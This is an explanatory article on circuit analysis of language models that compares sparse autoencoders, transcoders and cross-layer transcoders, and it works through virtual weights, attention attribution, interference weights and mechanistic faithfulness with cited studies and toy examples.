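# Transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and sparse autoencoders for circuit analysis of language models

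## What are sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and why do MLP layers complicate circuit analysis?

Circuit analysis is the attempt to explain a language model's behaviour by finding the internal parts responsible for it and working out how they affect one another. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute internally. A network's own parts rarely match concepts a person would recognise, so researchers train auxiliary networks that re-describe the model's internal numbers in more readable units. The standard one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The transcoder is similar but has a different training target, and the cross-layer transcoder, on which the AI company Anthropic based its circuit work in 2025, extends the transcoder across many layers. The choice between them matters most at the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers.

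### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model that turns up throughout this literature, it has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers. Each layer changes it twice, both times by addition:

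x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

(In Pythia, a family of open research models, attention and the MLP read x in parallel, but this doesn't affect anything below.) Because every component only adds to the residual stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything earlier layers have added. A component in layer 3 can therefore directly affect one in layer 20.

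Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, called the attention pattern, and adds a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions. If a researcher holds the pattern fixed, the head's output is a linear function of those positions' vectors.

The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get one number per neuron (Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons in each MLP layer), applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get a vector the size of the residual stream. The simplest such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many models use smoother or gated functions.

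Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to use as units of analysis. The usual explanation is superposition. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a model must represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Superposition causes interference between concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, explains that a readout along one concept's direction also picks up any overlapping concept that is present, which does little harm as long as few are present at once.

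A circuit is a small set of units and the links between them that together account for a behaviour of the model. A unit can be an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or a learned feature. To test whether a unit matters, researchers replace its activation with zero, its average or its value on a different prompt, and measure how the model's output changes.

### One architecture, two training targets

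A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a single hidden layer, much wider than its input. Researchers record a model's activations at one point and train the SAE to reproduce them while keeping nearly all of its hidden units at zero on any given input. Each hidden unit is called a feature and ideally represents one concept. A feature's encoder vector determines how strongly the feature activates, and its decoder vector is the direction the feature adds to the output, scaled by that activation.

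*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) keeps this architecture but changes what the network predicts. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input vector and learns to predict the layer's output vector. Others had proposed the idea earlier but had not explored it in detail.

| | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | activations at one chosen point | the vector entering an MLP layer |
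| Feature activations | z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) | z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) |
| Output | x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec | TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec |
| Target | x itself | MLP(x) |
| Loss | ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ | ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁ |

The encoder vectors are the rows of W_enc and the decoder vectors are the columns of W_dec. The first term of each loss is squared error. The second is the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ, which pushes most features to zero. Later designs get sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest feature scores at each position, and a JumpReLU SAE gives every feature its own learned threshold. Two measures of how well any of these networks performs are L0, the average number of features active per token, and reconstruction error, the part of the target that the output fails to reproduce.

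An SAE feature summarises a state of the model. A transcoder is an MLP, wider and far sparser than the one it replaces, so its features represent a computation. This is a stronger requirement than summarising a state, and it restricts transcoders to parts of the model that compute something with a definite input and output. SAEs can be trained to reconstruct any vector in the model, such as the residual stream, the input or output of an MLP layer, or the output of an attention layer. Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, has more than 400 SAEs, which according to Shi and colleagues cover three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

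### Building circuits from SAE features

The best-known method for turning SAE features into circuits comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They put SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and rewrite each activation vector as

x = (sum of active features) + bias + ε

where ε is the SAE's reconstruction error. Because they keep ε, the right-hand side equals x exactly and the model's output does not change. Features and errors both become nodes in a graph of the original model's computation.

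The next step is to find which nodes matter for a task. Suppose the prompts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the metric m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node is the change in m when the researcher runs the first prompt but sets that one node to its value on the second. Measuring this exactly requires a separate run of the model for every node, which is impractical when each SAE has tens of thousands of features. (*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still gives this amount of computation as its reason for replacing interventions with a regression.) Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effect as the change in the node's activation times the derivative of m with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all nodes at once. To improve accuracy, mainly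 in the early layers, they average the derivative over ten points between the two activations. They keep the nodes whose average effect over many examples exceeds a threshold, and they score links in a similar way, with derivatives at the first prompt of each pair.

Their main test was subject–verb agreement, including sentences in which a relative clause separates the noun from its verb. They set every node outside the circuit to its average and measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that survives, where 0 means no better than averaging everything and 1 means fully intact. About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma's. With neurons in place of features, half the performance took roughly 1,500 and 50,000. (They left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early nodes deal with specific words that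 differ between the discovery and test sentences.)

The neuron figures need correcting because Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of the vectors they studied as a neuron, including coordinates of an MLP layer's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B with the actual neurons inside the MLP and got circuits about a hundred times smaller than with MLP outputs. With a better attribution method, around 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. The original gap is therefore poor evidence that neurons cannot support small circuits.

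The circuits are interpretable, though. In the relative-clause sentences, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others mark where the clause begins and ends, and others promote the matching verb form. Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to make a classifier rely less on gender. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so gender predicted the label perfectly. A person then read the 67 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and removed them. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, near chance. This required no extra labelled data. The method also has the advantages of analysing the original model rather than a substitute and of including features written by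 attention layers in the graph.

The error nodes are the weak point. When Marks and colleagues removed those of the residual-stream SAEs, performance fell badly and did not recover at any circuit size. Removing those of the attention and MLP SAEs did less damage. An error node is a whole vector with no interpretation, so some of the reported faithfulness depends on components that nobody has explained. The size of the errors varies a lot. In the 2024 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues reported that they accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured Gemma Scope SAEs on their own task prompts and found 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22.

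*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a write-up of preliminary results from an AI Safety Camp project, reproduces the damage from removing residual-stream errors in Gemma 2 2B. It also finds that the faithfulness ratio is unreliable on prompts where the model scores the right verb only slightly above the wrong one, because the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. When the team kept only prompts on which the model was confident, the mean faithfulness of a circuit of about 1,000 nodes dropped from 0.833 to 0.526. That mean is misleading, because the circuit worked on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. The team selected nodes with the one-point derivative, which takes less compute, so these results don't directly refute the original numbers.

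### Attribution across an MLP layer

Suppose now that one SAE describes the input of an MLP layer and another its output. How much does an earlier feature, with activation z, contribute to a later one, with activation z'? Write y for the activation of the MLP in between. The usual estimate is activation times derivative:

attribution = z · (dz'/dz) = z · (dz'/dy) · (dy/dz)

We expect z to change from prompt to prompt, since an absent feature contributes nothing. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the problem is that dy/dz changes too. It depends on where each neuron's input falls on its nonlinear activation function, which depends on everything else in the residual stream at that position.

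A feature's attribution to a later feature through an MLP neuron can change between prompts even when the earlier feature's activation and the weights stay the same. Suppose a neuron computes y = ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the activations of two earlier features, and the later feature equals y. On one prompt, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, so the sum inside the ReLU is −0.3. The neuron is off, so a small change in a has no effect and the attribution of a is 0.5 × 0 = 0. On another prompt, a is still 0.5 but b = 0.9, so the sum is 0.4. The neuron is now on with slope 1, and the attribution of a is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

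Neither number exactly matches the effect of an intervention. On the second prompt, setting a to zero lowers the output by 0.4, because the neuron switches off before a reaches zero. On the first, raising a to 1 would turn the neuron on, even though the attribution is 0. Averaging the two prompts gives 0.25, which is wrong for both. In a real model, the path between two SAE features runs through thousands of neurons, because a typical feature is a dense combination of many neurons, and each neuron has its own nonlinearity. A transcoder removes those neurons from the path, which makes a fixed link between features possible.

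The downstream SAE can add its own nonlinearity. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) took public TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models, set one active feature to zero, and checked which features were active in the next SAE. The set of active features changed in 74–89% of cases. Derivatives taken before the intervention don't capture this change, because they are calculated with the set of active features held fixed. For one pair of SAEs, the median error of the predicted change was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Applying the TopK rule again to the predicted scores reduced the error to 0.121.

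The remaining 0.121 comes from curvature in the model itself. So for one feature, one layer and one prompt, the model is fairly close to linear, and much of the error came from the SAE's selection rule. With ReLU SAEs, which have no such cutoff, features switching on or off made up only 5% of the change. This near-linearity helps in explaining a single prompt, but the slope may be different on the next prompt, as it was for the neuron above.

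An attribution that changes with the input is suitable for explaining why a model gave a particular answer, but it is a problem for claims about how the model works in general. Li and Subramani built SAE circuits for individual examples of six tasks on Gemma 2 2B and looked for features that recurred in at least half of a task's examples. These shared features made up 17% of each example's circuit on average, from 2% on the lowest task to 41% on two-digit addition. In a task that asks the model to complete a sentence with the right person's name, removing the 256 shared features left accuracy at 100%, while removing the top tenth of each example's own features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template and that the features which pick out the name differ between examples. Some of this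 variation is expected, since different names presumably involve different features, but averaging over examples can therefore keep the template features and lose the ones that pick out the name.

Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a hypothetical case. A researcher wants to know what activates a certain feature after an MLP layer, and patching on one prompt shows that an earlier feature for Polish surnames is important. The researcher can't tell from this result whether a feature for English surnames would also activate the later feature on another prompt, or whether the later feature sometimes stays at zero when the Polish-surname feature is active, as the toy neuron does whenever b is low.

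## How do transcoders separate fixed links from their effect on one prompt?

Dunefsky and colleagues derive that, when transcoders replace the MLP layers, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one equals the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the prompt, multiplied by a weight that is the same for every prompt.

### The factorisation

Take a feature in a later layer's transcoder, with encoder vector e and bias b. Its activation is

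z' = ReLU(e · x + b)

where x is the residual stream entering that layer's MLP. Since x is the sum of everything earlier components have written, e · x is also a sum, with one term per component. The term for an earlier MLP layer is e · MLP(x_early). If that layer's transcoder is a good approximation, its output can take the place of the MLP's:

e · MLP(x_early) ≈ e · (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec) = z₁(d₁ · e) + z₂(d₂ · e) + … + b_dec · e

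Here zᵢ and dᵢ are the activation and decoder vector of feature i in the earlier transcoder, so feature i contributes zᵢ × (dᵢ · e) to the later feature's input. The dot product dᵢ · e is the virtual weight between the two features, and anyone with the trained transcoders can compute it without running the model on any text.

Suppose the earlier feature's decoder vector is (2, 1) and the later feature's encoder vector is (1, −0.5). The virtual weight is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5. The earlier feature contributes 6 to the later feature's input on a prompt where its activation is 4, and 0.75 on a prompt where its activation is 0.5. If everything else, including the bias, adds up to −2 on both prompts, the later feature's input is 4 on the first, so it is active, and −1.25 on the second, so it is off.

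Along the direct path, each unit of an earlier feature's activation adds the same amount to the later feature's input on every prompt. Only this amount is fixed, because the nonlinearity has moved into the feature activations. In the earlier example, the neuron y = ReLU(a + b − 1) had a response to a of zero on one prompt and one on the other. If it were a transcoder feature, the weight from a would be 1 on both prompts, so a = 0.5 would contribute 0.5 both times, and the value of b would determine whether the total exceeded zero. Paths through a third feature are not fixed, because they have an effect only on prompts where that feature is active.

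Language models also rescale the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer, by a factor that depends on the residual stream vector itself. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this factor as a constant, which they measure on the prompt being studied. The factor is the same for every contribution to a given feature at a given position, so it changes the size of the contributions but not their order. The ≈ sign is there because the virtual weight is exact for the transcoders but holds for the language model only to the extent that the transcoders imitate its MLP layers.

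### Attention heads

Links between token positions run through attention heads. Write p(t, s) for the weight a head at position t gives to position s, and W_OV for the fixed matrix it applies to the vector x_s there. The contribution from position s to our later feature is

p(t, s) × (e · W_OV x_s) = p(t, s) × ((W_OVᵀ e) · x_s)

The vector W_OVᵀ e acts like a new encoder vector applied at the source position. A feature from an earlier layer at that position, with activation z and decoder vector d, contributes z × p(t, s) × (d · W_OVᵀ e). Only the last factor is the same for every prompt. With an activation of 4, an attention weight of 0.2 and a last factor of 1.5, the contribution is 1.2.

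But p(t, s) also depends on earlier features. A head computes it by comparing a query vector from position t with key vectors from the source positions and normalising the scores so that the weights sum to one. An earlier feature can therefore change both what the head copies and how much it copies from each position. Dunefsky et al. and Ameisen et al. (Anthropic) both hold the attention pattern at its observed values and trace only the copying. This keeps the links linear but does not explain why the head attends to particular positions.

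Sometimes the choice of where to attend is the whole computation. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues' graph for this prompt has direct links from features on the earlier "Sally" token to features that promote the output "Sally". These links are correct but explain little, because the graph doesn't show why the model attends to "Sally". In the standard account of this behaviour, called induction, an attention head attends to "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current token. Older methods could already explain induction in two-layer models without MLPs, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their result might be considered a step backwards. They found the same gap on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where the graph linked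 the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly explain attention scores in terms of features. Before normalisation, an attention score is a product of the two positions' vectors, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the source. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, some of the relevant heads attend to names in general, and more specifically to names of aunts and uncles. An earlier group of heads had already added to the "Sally" token the information that it is an aunt's name. When the team steered the "name of aunt/uncle" features negatively at that token, only inside the attention scores of a chosen 3–10% of heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

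The number of routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by putting SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, but links through MLP layers were then no longer linear and could again be specific to one prompt. They had also tried combining transcoders with sparse replacements for the attention layers, but reconstruction errors built up and dominated the graphs.

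### From a feature back to tokens

To build a circuit for one prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues start at a feature of interest and work backwards. They compute the contribution of every transcoder feature in earlier layers, every attention head at every source position, and the token embedding. They keep the N largest, then repeatedly extend all the surviving paths back by one step and keep only the N with the largest contributions. Finally, they merge the paths into a graph, counting shared segments once. The search is greedy, so it can miss a path whose first step has a small contribution. It also ranks contributions from the highest down, so strongly negative ones tend to drop out.

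A second tool, the de-embedding of a feature, requires no prompt. It is a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Each score is the dot product of the token's embedding with the feature's encoder vector, which gives the token's direct effect on the feature. For one first-layer feature in GPT2-small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish and other Eastern European surnames. De-embeddings work best in the first layer, where the model has done little processing of the tokens. For a feature in a later layer, a researcher can follow its virtual weights back to first-layer features and read their de-embeddings.

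### The blind case studies

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether researchers can use these tools to discover what a feature does, or only to confirm what they already believe. They chose features at random from the ninth layer of GPT2-small and tried to work out what activated them without reading any text. They could refer to prompts and tokens only by number, but they could compute activations and circuits on those hidden prompts and use any information that doesn't depend on a prompt.

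Their main example is feature 355 of that layer, which they write as tc8[355] because they count layers from zero. They ran 12,800 prompts and found 11 on which the feature's activation exceeded 11. They picked prompt 5701, where the activation was 11.91 at token 37, and searched for the paths that led to that activation.

Two first-layer features at token 37 contributed strongly, and both had variants of a semicolon as their top de-embeddings. A seventh-layer feature at the same token also contributed, and its largest virtual weights from the first layer came from those two features. So token 37 was probably a semicolon. A contributing feature at token 36 had years such as 1973 and 1971 as its top tokens, and one at token 31 had an opening parenthesis as its top token.

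Token 35 took one more step because its contributing feature was in the seventh layer. The researchers looked at that feature's largest virtual weights from the first layer. One came from a feature for Eastern European surname endings and another from a feature for English surnames such as Burnett and Hawkins. The weights show that either kind of surname can activate the later feature, whichever one the prompt contains. Patching a single prompt couldn't show this in the Polish-surname example.

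The pattern was now an opening parenthesis, some unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon. Analysis of a second hidden prompt found another semicolon, parenthesis and year, along with a feature whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". The researchers guessed that tc8[355] activates on semicolons in academic citations, then checked the text. Prompt 5701 contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the other top examples also matched this guess.

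Many of those examples had a comma before the year, which the circuit had not shown. The comma made little difference in the original model, where the feature's activation was 12.48 with it and 12.13 without it. When the researchers replaced all the preceding MLP layers with transcoders, the comma still made little difference, but the activations were much too low, at 4.86 with it and 4.91 without it.

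The paper gives inconsistent counts of these studies. It first reports nine, then says that six of eight followed a stricter rule. That rule bans information about which first-layer features are active on the prompt, because those features nearly reveal its tokens. The appendix lists nine studies, seven of them under the stricter rule. The researchers themselves graded five as successful, two as mostly successful and two as failures. One success was a correct guess that a feature was largely uninterpretable. In one failure, they guessed that a feature activates on biology as a subject of study, but it also activates on chemistry, psychology and economics.

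One of the partial successes shows a more basic limit. The guess was that tc8[235] activates on past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but it activates only on forms of "caught", mainly the participle. In the original model, its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in the preceding layers, its activations were 16.45 and 9.00. The transcoders had lost most of the model's distinction between the two sentences, and reading their weights more carefully would not recover it.

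Results for nine features in one small model show that virtual weights sometimes carry enough information to predict what a feature responds to, though researchers had usually used a hidden prompt to choose which features to examine first. This evidence can't establish a success rate, because the sample is small and the people who proposed the method graded the results.

### Interference

The weights are harder to read without a prompt to narrow the search. Every transcoder feature has a virtual weight to every feature in every later layer, and most of these pairs are unrelated but still have nonzero weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that this happens because of superposition. The features' vectors overlap in the residual stream, so the links between them overlap too.

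For example, suppose three earlier features in a two-dimensional space should each activate only their matching later feature. The best arrangement puts the three decoder vectors 120° apart and points each later feature's encoder vector the same way as its partner's decoder vector. With vectors of length 1, the three intended weights are 1 and the six unintended weights are cos 120° = −0.5. If two of the features never occur together, an unintended link between them does no harm, so training is unlikely to remove it.

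Ameisen and colleagues found signs of this in an 18-layer research model. They listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, and many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. They then sampled 1,000 features and checked about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. Some of these links may matter on rare text that the sample missed. The test is ambiguous for negative weights, because a strong negative link may be what keeps two features from being active together.

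Virtual weights are therefore input-invariant algebraically, but a large one is weak evidence that the model ever uses the link. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a simple response called WeightLens, which keeps a transcoder feature's links from an earlier layer only if their weights are statistical outliers, with a z-score threshold of 3. Many strong links match those in prompt-specific graphs, but some of the selected ones don't hold across contexts. Given the 99.9999th-percentile result, a filter on size alone was unlikely to be enough.

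### Bringing the data back in

Ameisen and colleagues instead correct each weight by how often the two features are active together. Write V for the virtual weight, a_i for the activation of the earlier feature, a_j for that of the later one, and E for an average over many tokens. Expected residual attribution (ERA), a quantity that Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is

ERA = V × E[a_i, counted only where a_j > 0]

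The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the later feature is strongly active:

TWERA = V × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

In an example with V = 1.5 and four tokens, the earlier feature has activations 4, 2, 0 and 0, and the later feature has activations 3, 0, 1 and 0. The later feature is active on the first and third tokens, so the average in ERA is (4 + 0)/4 = 1 and ERA is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. For TWERA, E[a_i a_j] is 12/4 = 3 and E[a_j] is 4/4 = 1, so TWERA is 1.5 × 3/1 = 4.5. If the two features were never active together, both scores would be zero however large V was.

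For the game-name feature, sorting by TWERA removed many unrelated links and kept sensible ones, including a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee. But the scores depend on the text used for the averages, so computer code may give a different ranking from novels. The scores therefore describe typical use in that text and don't provide the prompt-free description that virtual weights seemed to offer.

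Many links with tiny virtual weights get high TWERA scores because their features are often active together, so the correction promotes some weak links as well as removing noise. A more serious problem is that both ERA and TWERA can miss inhibition. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for familiar people and things suppress features for "can't answer". If the suppression always worked, the two would never be active together, and both scores would be zero for this important link. Both scores also cover only the direct path through the residual stream and leave out attention.

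The clearest success came from restricting the analysis to a narrow subject. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights among these features made sense. Features that detect one of the numbers feed "lookup table" features, which detect combinations such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. That lookup feature feeds features for sums ending in 5, as does the one for 7 and 8.

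The factorisation explains why the lookup step is needed. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so its input on 1 + 4 plus its input on 2 + 3 must equal its input on 1 + 3 plus its input on 2 + 4. If the feature is active on the first two problems, it must also be active on at least one of the other two, neither of which sums to 5. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in a single step from the separate numbers. Addition is easier to study than most subjects, though, because its inputs can be listed completely, which let the researchers plot each feature's activation on every possible problem.

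### How much can filtering remove?

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, small enough that they could test individual weights directly. Replacing its MLP with a transcoder gives about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They define a weight's effectiveness as how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness as how much the prediction loss rises when they remove it.

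The largest direct weight from the input token "IN" to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight therefore makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect. This link involves no transcoder feature, so a badly trained transcoder can't be the cause. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights were helpful and connected it to Chinese punctuation and fragments of Chinese characters.

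Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from 3.38. But roughly 100 million weights remained, for a model with 2.9 million parameters, so this pruning doesn't solve the problem. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but finding them would mean measuring every weight, which takes a lot of computation even for a model this small. They regard ERA and TWERA as easily computed proxies for effectiveness and doubt that a more accurate score would help much. They think it is more promising to look for a different set of units, in which far fewer links matter.

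Another remedy is to make the links sparse during training. A sparsely connected transcoder learns a mask that sets most virtual weights to exactly zero, and the same links remain on every prompt. Because the mask doesn't select links by co-activation, it can keep inhibitory ones. In an early trial on the six-layer Pythia-70M, with a median of about 100 incoming links per feature, many features and links looked interpretable. However, reconstruction was poor and many features never activated, a problem that ordinary transcoders in the same trial also had. The method still takes its attention patterns from the original model, and its simplest form needs a mask entry for every pair of features, so memory grows with the square of the number of features.

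## Do transcoders represent an MLP layer better than sparse autoencoders or neurons?

Virtual weights are only as good as the transcoders they are computed from, so it matters how transcoders compare with the obvious alternatives. These are an SAE trained on the MLP layer's input or output, and the layer's own neurons.

### Tests against SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues made the first detailed comparison in 2024. They took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and judged each one from the text that activated it most strongly, without knowing which network it came from. They rated 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features as interpretable, a gap that could easily be chance. A larger difference was that 16 of the interpretable SAE features seemed to activate on a single token whatever the context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder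 features.

Dunefsky and colleagues also trained transcoders and SAEs with several sparsity penalties on GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, inserted each into the model, and measured how much the next-token prediction loss rose. At equal L0, the transcoders did as well as or better than the SAEs on all three models. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for the SAEs too. The SAEs in the first test reconstructed MLP inputs and those in the second reconstructed MLP outputs, so neither result applies to SAEs on the residual stream.

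Google's interpretability team got the opposite result on a more modern model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained transcoders on Gemma 2 2B and found that they raised the loss more than SAEs on the MLP outputs did at equal L0. They suggest four possible reasons:

- Transcoders may cope less well with larger models or with gated MLPs, which GPT2-small doesn't have.
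- The JumpReLU activation may help SAEs more than transcoders.
- One of the two teams may have made an implementation error.
- Other differences in training may matter, such as the 2024 transcoder paper's low learning rate and its lack of any method for preventing dead features, which never activate.

Nobody has established which of these is right, so the early advantage may have come from the training setup.

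Google's next release used a modified architecture. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained skip transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models. A skip transcoder adds a linear term to the output:

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec + W_skip x

The matrix W_skip approximates the roughly linear part of the MLP, so the features only have to represent the rest. This lowers the reconstruction error at a given L0. Links between features also stay linear, because an earlier feature passes through W_skip with a fixed weight. However, W_skip is dense, and the features don't describe what it computes.

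Interpretability is hard to measure by hand at scale, so researchers often have a language model describe a feature from text that activates it, then test whether the description predicts which other passages activate it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that transcoder features have scored higher than SAE features on such tests. But a feature that is easy to describe may still play no part in the model's computation. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

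*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) made a more tightly controlled comparison of reconstruction in FLUX.1, an image generator. It gave transcoders and SAEs the same architecture and training at three depths, separately for the parts of the network that process text and images. In all six cases the transcoders had similar or modestly lower error at equal L0. Even similar error is a good result for a transcoder, because it has to compute the MLP's output from the MLP's input, while an SAE on the MLP output is given the output it has to reconstruct.

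### A model with known units

These tests can't show whether a method finds the right features, because nobody knows what the right features of an ordinary model are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) therefore built a language model whose right features are known. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active contribute to the output at any token. This makes the neurons specialise. On an automated interpretability test where guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for the neurons of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

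The team trained a transcoder and an SAE on the output of the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For every neuron, they found the learned decoder vector closest to the neuron's output vector and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had a lower reconstruction error, 0.01 against 0.038.

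The SAE's poor result is surprising because the setup satisfies its assumptions exactly. Every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed set of 8,192, and the SAE was large enough to learn that set. Korznikov and colleagues think that it found other directions that reconstruct the outputs fairly well, and that the transcoder can't use many of these because it must predict the output from the input. The transcoder's advantage also held when they changed the number of active features and the rule for selecting them. At four active features, the similarity was 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the SAE.

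This is the best evidence that the transcoder's training target helps it find the units a layer computes with. But it comes from a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories, with MLP layers that were sparse by design. The transcoder had nearly the same form as the layer and exactly the right number of features. An ordinary MLP layer is dense and may have no such units to recover. Even in this model, a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so many of the transcoder's features pointed in noticeably different directions from the true ones.

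### Right output, wrong mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, explains that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs without computing them the way the layer does, a risk that SAEs don't carry. An SAE models a representation, so if its features are interpretable and add up to the activations, they validly describe what the activations contain, even if another description would be neater. A transcoder models a computation, and different computations can give the same outputs, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement computes its outputs the way the original does. An unfaithful transcoder can be accurate on its training data and still behave differently from the model on unusual inputs, and circuits built from it would describe steps that the model doesn't take.

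Each transcoder replaces only one layer and has to match that layer's output, which limits how far the two can diverge. Olah shows that they can diverge even so. In his toy model, the layer to imitate takes the absolute value of each input coordinate:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most coordinates are zero on any given input, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns the correct solution, with two features per coordinate. Olah then repeats one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), throughout the training data. The correct solution needs three active features on p. The transcoder instead learns a single feature that recognises p and outputs p:

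y = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, p·x is 3 on the repeated input, so the activation is 1 and the output is exactly right. On an input with only one nonzero coordinate, p·x is at most 1 and the feature stays off. The three correct features shift so that they no longer activate on p. One active feature therefore replaces three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. This happened when the repeated input made up only 5% of the data. The layer processes p like any other input, whereas a memorising feature would be correct if the layer had memorised p.

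The error becomes visible when the input changes slightly. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.5, the layer's first three outputs become (0.5, 1, 1). For the memorising feature, p·x falls to 2.5 and the activation falls to 0.5, so the outputs are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A researcher reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second output depends on the first input.

Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match these responses as well as the outputs. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For the first three coordinates at p, the two Jacobians are:

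| | Absolute-value layer | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

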